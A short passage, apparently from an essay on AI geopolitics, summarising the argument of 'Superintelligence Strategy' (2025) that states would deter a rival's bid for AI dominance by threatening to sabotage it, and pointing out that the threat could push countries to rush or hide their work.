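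Other countries probably wouldn't wait seven years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country that saw a rival approaching a decisive lead in AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing its data centres. They hope the threat of sabotage will stop anyone from trying to dominate the world. This resembles nuclear deterrence, but it could go wrong in the way Gubrud feared, because a country that expected an attack would have reason to hurry or hide its work. The threat also depends on being able to find the data centres, which nanotechnology would make much harder.
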